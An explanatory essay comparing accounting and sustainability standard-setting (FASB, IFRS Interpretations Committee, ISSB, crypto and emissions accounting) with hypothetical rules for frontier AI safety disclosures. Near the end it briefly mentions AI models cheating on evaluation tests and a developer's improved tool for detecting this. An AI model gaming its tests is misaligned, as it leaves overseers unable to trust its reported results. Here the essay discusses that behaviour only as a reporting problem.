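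FASB has since returned control of the agenda to the task force, but not the power to decide. The task force now recommends a solution by majority vote, and FASB decides whether to take up the project, publishes a draft for comment and votes on the final text. The Accountant listed 11 members of the new task force, five of whom were chief accountants of audit firms. The others came from companies that prepare accounts, such as Citigroup, and from firms that analyze them, such as Moody's. The task force's first recommendation to become a standard was a rule about which company counts as the buyer in certain mergers, according to Accounting Today's *FASB issues standard on acquirers in business combinations*.

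Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026) describes a question about data centers, whose owners sign electricity contracts that can last up to 20 years. Such a contract often meets the accounting definition of a derivative, in which case changes in its market value affect reported profit. A company can avoid this if it is likely to take physical delivery throughout the contract. But a company that may not need all the power, or whose building may be finished late, can't easily show that this is likely.

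The task force recommended that FASB consider requiring physical delivery of either 90% of the contracted power, with certain exceptions, or 70%, with no exceptions. A company that contracts for 1,000 gigawatt-hours and expects to take 800, settling the other 200 in cash, would pass the 70% test. It would fail the 90% test unless the exceptions covered at least half of the power settled in cash.

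The question went to FASB because neither percentage follows from the existing wording. A committee that only interprets a rule can say what "probable" delivery means in a given contract, but it can't replace "probable" with 70%.

### Explaining a rule without changing it

The IASB's interpretive body, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, has 14 voting members. When someone submits a question, the committee asks whether the issue is widespread, whether companies handle it differently and whether existing standards already give an adequate basis for answering it.

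If the standards don't settle the question and the gap is narrow, the committee can write an interpretation, which becomes part of the standards. It publishes a draft for comment, normally for 90 days, unless four or more IASB members object. The final text can go to the IASB if no more than four committee members vote against it. The IASB must then approve it in public by the same eight or nine votes a standard needs. The committee can also ask the IASB to amend the standard.

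If the standards do settle the question, the committee publishes an agenda decision explaining why no new rule is necessary and, usually, how the existing ones apply. The public normally has 60 days to comment on a draft. An agenda decision is stopped if four IASB members object, while stopping a new standard takes six objections on a board of 14. The stricter test makes sense because if several of the people responsible for the standards disagree about what they mean, the standards probably don't settle the question.

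An agenda decision can't add or change a requirement, but it has considerable force in practice. In 2019, BDO's *Recent agenda decisions* described agenda decisions as not authoritative but highly persuasive. The current Handbook goes further and requires companies to follow the explanation in an agenda decision, because that explanation gets its authority from the standards themselves. Companies get "sufficient time" to change their accounting, and how long they get depends on how much new information or work they need.

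The distinction between explaining a standard and changing it limits the committee, though it can look minor to a company that has to redo its accounts. In an agenda decision, the committee has to show how its answer follows from words that the IASB has already approved, and critics can check each step.

### Cryptocurrency, from 2019 to 2023

Companies began holding bitcoin before any accounting standard mentioned it. In November 2018 the IASB declined to start a project and asked the committee to consider an agenda decision instead, according to IAS Plus' *Holdings of cryptocurrencies*.

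The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (2019) applies existing definitions to digital currencies, such as bitcoin, that no government or other party issues and that give the holder no contract with anyone. Under the standards, cash is the medium of exchange in which companies measure all their transactions. The committee knew of no cryptocurrency that people used that widely, so it concluded that these currencies aren't cash. They aren't financial assets either, because they are neither shares in a company nor contractual rights to receive money.

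Cryptocurrency fits the definition of an intangible asset, the category that includes patents, because a holder can sell it separately, it has no physical substance, and it carries no right to a fixed amount of money. A company that holds cryptocurrency for sale in the ordinary course of business treats it as inventory instead.

The logic is sound, but the result is odd because few people buy bitcoin for the reasons they buy patents. The committee could not create a more suitable category, but it did make practice more uniform. EY (2019) told companies that they could no longer apply the financial instruments standard to these holdings or develop their own policy.

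A working group of the American Institute of CPAs reached a similar conclusion less officially in December 2019, when it wrote in non-binding guidance that cryptocurrencies were generally intangible assets. The effect was harsher under US GAAP, because a company had to write its holding down to the lowest market value during the period and could never write it back up.

Suppose a company buys bitcoin for $10 million in January. The holding is worth $6 million in June and $14 million at the end of the year.

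| Rule | Value in the year-end accounts | Effect on the year's profit |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP before the 2023 standard | $6 million | $4 million loss |
| GAAP under the 2023 standard | $14 million | $4 million gain |
| IFRS, intangible asset at cost | $10 million | None |
| IFRS, intangible asset at current value, if an active market exists | $14 million | None; $4 million gain outside profit |

FASB declined to act in October 2020 because it saw little evidence that the problem was widespread. The following year it asked the public what it should work on. FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Crypto Assets* (2022) reports 522 responses, of which 445 dealt only with digital assets. Of those, 308 supported one company's recommendation to use fair value, and most of these supporters described themselves as individual investors or small-business owners. Institutional investors and other professional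 readers of accounts did not make the subject their top priority.

Counting the letters would therefore have been a misleading guide to what professional investors wanted. But the campaign's complaint had merit. Companies and auditors also told FASB's staff that the old method misrepresented the assets and that finding the lowest price across several exchanges was expensive. Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Accounting Rulemakers Pressed Overseas About Feds View of Crypto Project* reported that the number of companies using crypto terms in their SEC filings had risen from 104 in 2020 to 801. Seven members of Congress had also asked for a project, and FASB added one in May 2022. The letters probably did more to raise the subject's priority than to determine FASB's answer.

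A month earlier, the IASB had voted against a project of its own because it thought cryptocurrencies weren't widely used in most of the 140 jurisdictions that apply its standards. Both boards may have been right about the companies they set standards for.

In December 2023 FASB issued its standard, which requires companies to measure qualifying crypto assets at fair value and report changes in that value in profit. The standard applies to financial years beginning after December 15, 2024, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases Standard on Crypto Assets* (2023). FASB issued it a little over three years after first declining to act and 19 months after taking up the project.

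The standard immediately raised new questions. It gives no guidance on wrapped tokens, which represent a crypto asset on a different network, and KPMG's *Accounting for and disclosure of certain crypto assets* (2023) predicted that disputes over them would continue. FASB has since started a project to cover them, according to WICPA's *FASB takes up new crypto transfers project* (2025). PYMNTS's *FASB to Consider Digital Assets Standards in 2026* (2025) reported that FASB is also considering whether some digital assets count as cash equivalents.

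### When is an AI model "substantially modified"?

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define the phrase. Developers change their products all the time, so how often they must report depends on how the phrase is interpreted.

Suppose a developer releases a model in September with a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. The developer's report concludes that the risk is acceptable, partly because of the filter. In November, biologists complain that the filter also blocks legitimate research, and the developer loosens it without changing the model. Does the developer owe the public a new report?

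A committee like the IASB's would first find out whether the question comes up often. Its staff would ask developers, evaluators and the state how they read the phrase. If one developer publishes a new report whenever it changes a safeguard, and another does so only after retraining a model, readers can't tell what it means when a developer publishes no report.

The committee would then consider what "version of a model" means. It could refer only to the trained model, in which case the filter is irrelevant, or to the product that people use. The law somewhat supports the second reading, because it requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and this developer's assessment relied on the filter. If the change could reverse the report's conclusion, the old report might mislead its readers.

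Members who found that argument convincing could publish the equivalent of an agenda decision, concluding that the developer should issue a new report in these circumstances. By the same reasoning, a developer that only redesigned the menus in its app would not have to issue a new report. A developer that gave an unchanged model new tools should issue one if the tools could affect the risk.

The committee might want a numerical test, such as treating a modification as substantial if it doubles the rate of successful attacks. Such a rule would be easier to apply and audit, but it would be a new requirement, because the law gives no basis for choosing doubling over an increase of 50%. In the IASB's system, it would need at least a formal interpretation, with a public draft and the board's approval.

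A private committee couldn't add that requirement to a California statute by any procedure. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the courts decide what it means. Unless the state gave the committee's answers some legal status, they would have about as much force as agenda decisions had in 2019. They could still help a developer show it had acted reasonably and help an auditor decide whether a report was missing.

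An AI committee that sought public comment on its answers would struggle to keep up with model releases. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. A 60-day comment period would take up most of that interval, and the committee would also need time to research the question and write its answer. FASB's task force of the 1980s, whose decisions took effect immediately after its meetings, could have kept up. An AI committee could issue a provisional answer at once and revise it after public comment, though some developers would then have to change their reports twice.

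## What does a conceptual framework contribute?

A board writing a new standard has no approved text to reason from, as a committee interpreting an existing standard does. FASB and the IASB have therefore each published a conceptual framework that explains what financial reporting is for and what makes information useful. The IASB's version, the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, is mainly meant to help the board keep its standards consistent and to help companies choose an accounting method when no standard covers a transaction.

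Neither framework overrides a standard. The IASB may depart from its concepts if it explains why, and changing the concepts does not change existing standards. FASB's concepts are not part of GAAP, and FASB has removed all references to them from its codified rules, according to PLI's *FASB’s Conceptual Framework and a Related Chief Accountant Statement*. A company that follows a FASB standard therefore complies with GAAP even if the standard contradicts the framework.

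### Users and useful information

Both boards write mainly for existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors, who use accounts to decide whether to put money into a company or keep it there. The IFRS Foundation explains that many of these people cannot make a company answer their questions, so they depend on what it publishes. Managers can get the figures internally. Regulators and the public may find the accounts useful but are not the main audience. Investors and lenders also want different information, and the IASB tries to meet the needs of as many of them as possible.

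Under both frameworks, information must be relevant and must faithfully represent what it describes. The IASB lists four other qualities that make such information more useful, but they cannot make an irrelevant or misleading figure useful.

| Quality | What it means |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The information could change a user's decision, by helping to predict something or by checking an earlier prediction |
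| Faithful representation | The description is as complete, neutral and free from error as possible |
| Comparability | Users can see similarities and differences between companies or years |
| Verifiability | Knowledgeable, independent observers could broadly agree that the description is faithful |
| Timeliness | The information arrives in time to affect decisions |
| Understandability | The presentation is clear and concise for readers who know something about business |

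Some of these terms have narrower meanings than they suggest. An estimate that turns out to be wrong can still count as "free from error" if the company called it an estimate, explained its limits and correctly applied a suitable method. Comparability does not require uniformity. Using the same annual depreciation rate for a factory that will last ten years and one that will last forty would make different things look alike.

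### Is a promised repair a liability?

FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2021) defines an asset as a present right to an economic benefit, and a liability as a present obligation to transfer one. The IASB's definitions are longer but have the same core elements. Most other categories follow from these two. Equity is assets minus liabilities, and income and expenses are changes in equity that don't come from dealings with owners.

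Suppose a manufacturer announces in December that it will replace its factory roof next year for $200,000. Under the definition, the December accounts should show a liability only if the company already has an obligation to someone else. It has none, because no outsider can hold the directors to the plan. This is true even if the roof leaks and the replacement is almost certain. FASB uses roof repair as an example of work that may be sensible but that a company has no obligation to do.

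The manufacturer also sold 10,000 pumps this year and promised to repair any that fail within three years. It expects 2% to fail, at a cost of $500 each. The promise is a liability of about $100,000 today because the sales already commit the company to making these repairs. Uncertainty about which pumps will fail affects the size of the liability, not whether it exists.

The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* covers less obvious cases, two of which appear in the table.

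| Promise or duty | Liability today? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the company's own roof | No | The company owes the work to nobody |
| Repair faulty pumps under warranty | Yes | Each sale created an obligation to a customer |
| Overhaul an aircraft every three years, as the law requires | No | The airline could sell the aircraft first |
| Clean up existing pollution under a published policy that the company has always honored | Yes | The people affected have good reason to expect it |

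Under the IASB's framework, a company has an obligation if it has no practical ability to avoid a payment, and a way out that would require it to stop trading doesn't count. The airline can sell one aircraft, but it could hardly sell its whole fleet and keep trading. An accountant could therefore argue from the framework that two years of flying have already created part of the liability, although the standard takes precedence over the framework.

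The rule about roofs also keeps companies from smoothing their profits, as some did with wartime reserves. If a company could record future repairs as liabilities, it could take a $200,000 charge in a good year and reverse it in a bad one.

### Cost or current value?

The frameworks are less definite about measurement. A company can start from what it paid for an asset or use a current value, so the same bitcoin holding could appear at $10 million or $14 million under different rules.

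FASB added a measurement chapter to its conceptual framework in July 2024. The chapter describes two systems, one based on entry prices (what a company pays to acquire something) and the other on exit prices (what it would receive on selling). FASB considers both relevant and faithful, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Chief Accountant on the Updated Conceptual Framework in FASB Standard Setting* (2024). The chapter helps the board compare the two systems but doesn't determine which one to use for bitcoin, which FASB had already decided in its 2023 standard.

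### Why the framework took so long

According to the SEC Historical Society, FASB's two predecessors tried for decades to agree on a statement of basic concepts and failed. Part-time membership and quarrels between audit firms had weakened their rules, and also made it harder to agree on a framework. A general concept is probably harder to agree on than a single rule, because it commits members to positions on questions that haven't come up yet.

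FASB had full-time members and put the framework on its first agenda in 1973, but it didn't complete the original plan until December 1985, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. By then it had issued 88 standards, so a new board evidently doesn't have to finish its concepts before it writes rules. FASB decided in 2014 to revise the framework more comprehensively, according to Munter (2024), then the SEC's chief accountant. The 2024 measurement chapter completed the revised framework, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB issues new chapter of Conceptual Framework*.

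FASB reached agreement on its conceptual framework partly by keeping it vague. Some accountants wanted to measure assets and liabilities first and treat profit as the change in them. Others wanted to start with profit, by matching each year's revenue with the costs of earning it. One audit firm told FASB of a study in which respondents preferred the second approach by more than 11 to 1. FASB defined its terms by reference to assets and liabilities but kept some of the language of matching, and commentators thought the framework leaned only slightly toward the first approach. FASB's current framework explicitly gives priority to assets and liabilities.

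### How the board's votes changed

*The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014), a doctoral study at Emory University, investigated how such a small tilt could have become settled doctrine. It compared board members chosen before and after FASB completed the original framework in December 1985.

The study used comment letters from FASB's sponsoring organizations, which represented auditors, companies, investors and academics. It scored each letter from strong opposition to strong support, then matched the score to the vote of any board member from the same background. This produced 762 matched votes on 152 standards issued up to 2007.

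| | Members chosen before the framework | Members chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents, all votes | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| Dissents, matched votes | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| Opposition from the matching organizations | 21.2% | 30.7% |

Members voted more alike over time, while the organizations they came from grew more hostile. If the later standards had just been less controversial, opposition should have fallen in both groups.

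Two findings suggest that the selection of new members mattered more than their absorbing the board's views after they arrived. Three members chosen before the framework stayed on afterwards and dissented on 24.4% of their later votes, compared with 9.7% for newer colleagues voting on the same standards. Ten people had signed the organizations' letters before they joined the board, and the letters signed by those chosen after 1985 were more favorable to FASB's proposals than other letters were.

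The remaining dissents also changed. Later members cast 18 dissenting votes on standards involving fair value, and in 11 of them the member wanted fair value used even more.

Chakravarthy suggests that FASB settled on one reading of its ambiguous conceptual framework and that its trustees then chose members who shared it. But the trustees select members in private, and candidates who disagreed may have turned the job down. The savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s also increased support for fair value, and members with financial backgrounds began joining the board in 1993. The study can't separate these causes, so it provides much stronger evidence that the board became more uniform than that the framework caused the change.

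### Reasons or excuses?

Critics suspect that boards decide first and find a supporting concept later. In 1979 the accounting scholars Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that accounting theories mostly supply excuses for positions that people hold out of self-interest. Chakravarthy raises the related possibility that the framework works as a "buffer" by making decisions look rational, which reassures the people affected and discourages them from interfering.

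The measurement chapter partly supports these critics. If entry and exit prices can both be relevant and faithful, a board can choose either and cite the framework. The qualities of useful information are similarly flexible, because a board can defend a precise figure as verifiable or an uncertain one as relevant.

The definitions are harder to bend. They rule out the roof reserve even when a company wants one, and they led the IASB's interpretations committee to put bitcoin in the same category as patents, a result few people would have chosen for convenience. The IASB must also publish its reasons when it departs from its concepts, so outsiders can at least see the inconsistency. The Emory votes suggest that members who dissented to demand more fair value believed in the idea, since members who only wanted cover would have had little reason to dissent in that direction.

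### A trial framework for AI safety claims

Frontier AI developers have no comparable shared framework. The trial version below is modeled on the accounting frameworks. No board has adopted its definitions, and its figures are hypothetical.

Its first task is to choose the users.

| Possible user | Decision | Information wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to hold the developer's shares | Risks that could cost the company money |
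| Governments | Whether to investigate or restrict a model | Full test results, including how attacks succeeded |
| Customers | Whether to build on the model | How it behaves in their own work, including harmless requests it refuses |
| People exposed to harm | Whether to object, campaign or sue | The chance and scale of harm, whoever pays for it |

These needs conflict. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and the developer would have to pay $50 million of it. A report for investors might leave the risk out as too small to affect the share price, but the people who would bear the other $950 million would want it disclosed.

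The IASB treats investors as the primary users of financial reports because many of them cannot require companies to give them information directly. By the same reasoning, the primary users of AI safety disclosures should be the people exposed to harm. Governments can often compel disclosure, and large customers can ask for it in their contracts, but people exposed to harm usually can do neither. Most of them would rely on journalists and researchers to read the reports, much as small investors rely on advisers. It is harder to say what information is relevant to them, though, because they make no single decision comparable to buying a share.

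Governments' need for detail creates another conflict, because a public account of a successful attack could help the next attacker. Accounting has a partial remedy. In an example from the IFRS Foundation, a company in a patent dispute may withhold details that would seriously damage its case, but it must still disclose the dispute and explain why it withheld them. An AI developer could likewise disclose an attack publicly, explain why it withheld some details, and give the government the full account.

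Four terms could then take the place of assets and liabilities:

- A capability is a harmful task that a stated version of a model can do now, with stated tools and effort.
- A safeguard is a measure, already working and under the developer's control, that makes harm less likely or less severe.
- Residual risk is the chance and scale of the harm that remains with the safeguards in place.
- An incident is an event during the reporting period in which the model caused harm or a safeguard failed.

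"Already working" in the definition of a safeguard works like "present" in the definition of a liability. A filter that a developer promises to add next month is not a safeguard, just as the promised roof is not a liability. Residual risk is harder to match to equity, because equity is assets minus liabilities, and nobody can subtract a safeguard from a capability without a common unit.

Accounting's treatment of future events would be a bad model for reporting residual risk from AI. FASB does not count a business risk as a liability even when the event that would create an obligation is virtually certain. An AI report that followed this rule would omit every harm that had not happened yet. Residual risk has to include those harms, so it will always be an estimate.

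### Testing a claim against the qualities

Suppose a developer announces that its model "stays below" the company's threshold for biological risk. The threshold is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of novices who can complete a laboratory exercise. In a trial, 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 50 succeed with it, a rise of two points.

The claim is relevant if it could change someone's decision, such as a government's decision to restrict the model. It can do that only if the exercise resembles what an attacker would need to do and the novices have the same tools as the model's real users.

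Faithful representation requires more than the announcement contains. A complete account would give the threshold, the version of the model, the safeguards in use, the novices' backgrounds and any trials the developer abandoned. Neutrality is doubtful if the developer set the threshold after seeing the results. The sample is also small. Its 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the model's true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 14. "Stays below" therefore overstates the evidence. A faithful version would report that the best estimate is below the threshold but that the trial could not rule out a rise above it.

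A second developer could set its threshold at five points, test graduate students, and make the same announcement, but the two announcements would be no more comparable than the 99% figures. A common trial would help, but it could also hide real differences. If one model can operate laboratory equipment and the other only produces text, a written exercise might make them look equally risky.

An auditor could check the trial records and recalculate the figures, which the IASB accepts as indirect verification. This would be easier than recruiting another hundred novices to verify the result, which an auditor would struggle to do. The auditor could also verify a range instead of a single number.

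To be timely, the result must come before the model's release. If the measured effect remained at two points, the developer would need about 120 people in each group to rule out a ten-point rise, more than twice as many as it tested. Recruiting them could delay the release, or the developer could release the model without the answer.

The announcement does well on understandability, but only because it leaves out the uncertainty. The IFRS Foundation warns that leaving out complex information can make a report easier to read but also misleading.

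Relevance and verifiability conflict when the developer has a second test that is easier to verify but less relevant. Suppose the model also answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology and scores 62%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, against a threshold of 70%. Any team with the questions can repeat the test quickly, and the model is clearly below the threshold. But choosing the right answer from a list is not much like working in a laboratory.

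The IASB starts with the most relevant information and asks whether a company can represent it faithfully. If the uncertainty is too great, the board may prefer a slightly less relevant measure that is more certain, or keep the uncertain estimate and require an explanation. Under this approach, the developer would probably have to report the trial and its wide range first, and give the question score as supporting evidence. A board that put verifiability first would let the developer report the 62% first and present it as a clear pass. How a framework ranks the qualities could therefore change what the public is told about the same model.

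The framework would still leave open whether uncertain evidence should count for or against the developer. The IASB asks companies to be cautious under uncertainty but doesn't generally require stronger evidence for good news than for bad, though it allows individual standards to do so. An AI standard could reasonably let a developer claim to be below a threshold only if its evidence ruled out a result above that threshold. The developer in the example would then have to run a larger trial or withdraw the claim.

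## How did sustainability standards cope with immature measurement?

A developer whose trial is too small to settle a question still has to decide what to publish. Companies that report on sustainability issues such as climate change have the same problem. The ISSB, the IASB's sister board, wrote its first two standards for figures that many companies had never collected and most would have to estimate.

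### Six ratings of the same companies

Before 2021, several organizations offered companies rules for sustainability reports. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) focused on a company's effects on people and the environment. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote standards for 77 industries to give investors information. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) made 11 recommendations about climate risk. Many such rules were voluntary, so a company could often follow one set, mix several or publish nothing.

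Rating agencies combined whatever information they could find into a single score for a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The agencies agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. Credit ratings, which have a much clearer subject (the chance that a company defaults), correlate at 0.99.

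The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much each kind of disagreement contributed.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying and labor practices, but one gives labor practices more weight | 6% |

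Agreeing on topics and their weights would therefore have left more than half of the disagreement unresolved. The researchers used their own categories, but they got consistent results with SASB's categories and with data from 2017. The study also found that an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. An AI evaluator with a good general opinion of a developer could easily show the same bias.

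The paper described potential benefits of harmonizing what companies disclose. But Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardizing the ratings, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and encourage companies to manipulate it. These positions are compatible, since a standard-setter can specify how companies count emissions and still let analysts disagree about which company is greener.

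### Fifteen months from draft to standard

In March 2021 the IFRS Foundation's trustees recruited people from SASB, the TCFD and other reporting initiatives to a working group. The group published a prototype standard in November, the same month the trustees announced the ISSB. Several of these bodies later became part of the foundation, though GRI stayed separate.

To save time, the trustees let the ISSB's chair and vice-chair publish exposure drafts in March 2022, before the board had enough members to vote. ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* reports 735 responses to the draft on general requirements, and ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* reports 690 to the draft on climate. Preparers sent the most responses. Almost all respondents accepted the proposals on governance and strategy but split over disclosing emissions by suppliers and customers.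 Most investors wanted the figures, while many companies doubted they could get the data.

The board issued both standards on June 26, 2023. IFRS S1 requires a company to disclose the sustainability risks and opportunities that could affect its prospects, and IFRS S2 sets more detailed requirements for climate.

FASB and the IASB took almost four years to go from their first exposure draft on revenue to a final standard. The ISSB could move faster because it borrowed its structure from the TCFD and much of its industry guidance from SASB. It also had the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a 2004 standard for counting a company's emissions, and a common unit for adding different gases together, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. An AI board would start without a comparable measurement standard or common unit, so copying the ISSB's procedure would probably not make it as fast.

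### When a company lacks the data

The ISSB expected that companies would differ widely in skills, budgets and access to data. It made allowances for these differences, but attached a duty to most of the allowances.

| Problem | What the company may do | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| A financial effect is too uncertain for a useful number | Describe the effect in words | Explain why there is no number, name the affected lines in the accounts and give a combined figure if that would be useful |
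| Information is expensive to find | Rely on what is available "without undue cost or effort" | Use everything relevant it already knows |
| Its systems are not ready in the first year | Leave out supply-chain emissions, topics other than climate and the previous year's figures; publish later than the accounts | Disclose that it has covered only climate, if so |
| Useful measures differ by industry | Select from the industry guidance or use other suitable metrics | Consider whether the guidance applies and report metrics typical of its industry |
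| A figure is an estimate | Give a range for some figures | Identify the most uncertain amounts and explain the assumptions behind them |

The phrase "undue cost or effort" comes from accounting, where the IASB had used it for estimates such as expected losses on loans. A small company may search less thoroughly for information than a large one if the search would cost it proportionately more. But every company must make some effort, and the ISSB expects more where the information would be more useful to investors.

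A company may also leave out numbers for future financial effects if it lacks the skills or resources to produce them. This exemption would be dangerous for frontier developers, because one might claim that nobody on its staff could run a difficult test. ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) limits a similar allowance for scenario analysis by noting that a company with the resources can invest in the skills. On that reasoning, inexperience would excuse a university laboratory but not a large developer.

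The requirement to identify uncertain amounts would be easier to adopt. Australia's version, in AASB's *Judgements, uncertainties and errors*, requires a company to name each highly uncertain amount and disclose the sources of the uncertainty. The developer in the novice trial would have to flag its two-point result and explain that it had tested only 50 people in each group.

The ISSB avoided telling companies how to run their businesses. A company with no process for managing a climate risk can still comply with the standards if it discloses that it has none. But it can't claim to comply "except for" the parts it found difficult, because the ISSB bans qualified statements of compliance.

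### One purchase of steel, three totals

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol divides a company's emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, from mining raw materials to customers' use of its products.

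Suppose a furniture maker buys 5,000 tonnes of steel for $4 million. It can't put a meter on the supplier's furnace, so it estimates:

emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity

| Source of the emission factor | Calculation | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own figure, unverified | 5,000 tonnes × 0.8 | **4,000 tonnes** |
| A verified national average per tonne of steel | 5,000 tonnes × 2.0 | **10,000 tonnes** |
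| A national average per dollar spent on steel | $4 million × 1.5 kg | **6,000 tonnes** |

The company could defend any of these totals. The ISSB tells companies to give priority to direct measurement, data from their own value chain, data that fits the time, place and technology, and verified data. It doesn't rank these qualities, so the company could defend the supplier's figure as the most specific or the national average per tonne as verified. The third method is the crudest, since a 25% rise in the price of steel would raise the estimate to 7,500 tonnes even if the company bought no more steel. But the ISSB presumes that industry averages can give reliable estimates, so a company with nothing better may use this method.

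The company must disclose its method and the extent to which its total relies on data from its value chain and on verified data. A reader comparing two furniture makers would then know that one used its supplier's figure and the other used a national average, but still couldn't convert one total into the other. George May's 1932 plan for accounting had the same weakness.

The ISSB was stricter about Scope 2 emissions. Suppose a company uses 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and also has a contract to buy wind power. Its emissions are 4,000 tonnes based on the grid average, but could be zero based on the contract. The ISSB thought a free choice between the two methods would make reports less comparable and favor flattering figures, so it requires every company to report the grid-based figure. The company must also describe the contract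 if that would help readers, and may report the contract-based figure as well.

This is a useful model for AI safety claims. A board could require every developer to report the share of attackers who succeed within ten attempts. It could also let developers add a figure from their own method if they think the required figure is misleading.

The ISSB let companies choose how to count emissions from operations they partly own, but required them to report their consolidated group's emissions separately from those of other investments. Suppose a company owns 40% of a plant but doesn't control it, and the plant emits 100,000 tonnes. Under the GHG Protocol, the company counts 40,000 tonnes in Scope 1 if it counts emissions by ownership share, and none if it counts them by control. Separate reporting lets readers see that the 40,000 tonnes came from an investment outside the group.

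Estimates also improve over time. If the furniture maker used the supplier's figure and later learns that last year's steel produced 1.0 tonne of emissions per tonne, it must normally revise last year's total from 4,000 to 5,000, show the difference and explain it. In financial accounts, by contrast, a company puts a change of estimate into the current year's profit, because the change also affects its assets or liabilities. A change in an emissions estimate has no such effect, and revising the old figure shows readers the trend more clearly. An AI developer with a better tool for detecting cheating could similarly run it on last year's test records, so that readers don't conclude the model got worse when only the detection improved.

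### Adoption and retreat

The ISSB can't make any company follow its standards. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted them by July 22, 2026, and 11 more that planned to. S&P Global had counted 21 adopters as of January 1. The 35 include jurisdictions where use is voluntary and jurisdictions that have altered the text. An IFRS Foundation count in ESG Post's *36 jurisdictions align with ISSB sustainability standards* included jurisdictions that were still adapting their rules. Of the 17 jurisdictions it profiled, 14 had committed to full adoption.

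Governments have since both tightened and relaxed their reporting requirements. South Korea lowered the threshold for mandatory reporting by listed companies, which starts in 2028, from 30 trillion won of assets to 10 trillion. Brazil had made reporting compulsory from January 2026, but in June its securities regulator let companies opt out if they explain why. New Zealand has proposed replacing its own climate standard with one based on IFRS S2. The new standard would not become mandatory until 2033.

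The United States retreated furthest. The SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, but lawsuits kept them from taking effect, and in 2025 its new leadership stopped defending them in court. On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding them, saying they were too costly and exceeded its legal authority. California has kept its own law, which requires large companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from November 10, 2026, and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. A court has blocked a second California law, on climate-related financial risk.

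The European Union has its own, broader standards, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). Amendments that took effect in March 2026 greatly reduced the number of companies that must use them, and in July the European Commission adopted a revised version.

The ISSB also eased its own rules. *Amendments to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Disclosures* (2025), which applies from 2027, lets companies, chiefly banks and other financial firms, limit one category of Scope 3 to emissions from their loans and investments, leaving out derivatives. Banks and insurers may also choose how to classify borrowers by industry, instead of using the one system the original standard prescribed. They must explain their choices. Two banks with the same customers may now sort them into different industries, so the amendments gave up some comparability to make the rules easier to follow.

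### Are the reports more comparable?

Companies are at least converging on fewer sets of standards. *Global sustainability reporting edges towards uniform standards, study finds* (Umesh, 2026) reported that many large companies were moving toward the ISSB's standards and the ESRS. The Institute for Sustainable Finance found Canadian companies settling on fewer frameworks but described reporting as maturing "slowly" (Sustainability Online, *Canadian firms are consolidating sustainability reporting around fewer frameworks, says ISF*, 2026).

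Companies can use a framework while following very little of it. ESG Post's *IFRS reports growing adoption of ISSB standards across 30 jurisdictions* cites an earlier IFRS Foundation review, which found that 82% of companies had disclosed information in line with at least one of the TCFD's 11 recommendations, but fewer than 3% had met all of them.

Independent assurance is also patchy. A review of 13 of Nigeria's largest listed companies could confirm it at only four, according to B&FT's *Lessons from early adopters of IFRS S1, S2* (2026). Canada and Chile had no proposal to make assurance mandatory when IAS Plus' *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* compared national rules.

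This evidence covers which frameworks companies use and how fully they apply them. It is good evidence that their reports look more alike, but there is little evidence so far that two companies with the same emissions would report similar totals. That is a harder test, and the steel example fails it. Berg and colleagues' data can't settle the question because they predate the ISSB. The standards are also new, and companies may omit Scope 3 in their first year.

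### Investors or everyone?

Critics had a more basic disagreement with the ISSB about whom the reports should serve. Under the ISSB's standards, information is material if leaving it out could influence investors and lenders. GRI's standards cover a company's main effects on the economy, the environment and people. The EU requires both kinds of information, an approach known as double materiality.

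Suppose a drinks company takes so much water that nearby farmers lose $20 million of crops. If the company expects a lawsuit, a tax or a boycott, investors need to know, and the ISSB's standards cover the issue. If the farmers are too poor to sue and nobody else objects, the loss may never affect the company's prospects. The company could then leave the loss out of an ISSB report, but an ESRS or GRI report should include it if it is significant.

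The ISSB replies that a company's effects on others overlap with the risks to its own profits. A company depends on workers, customers and natural resources, so harm to them often reduces its profits eventually. The board also wanted a baseline that every country could accept and add to. Finally, writing for a single audience makes it easier to decide what belongs in a report, because a report for everyone would have to serve people who want very different things.

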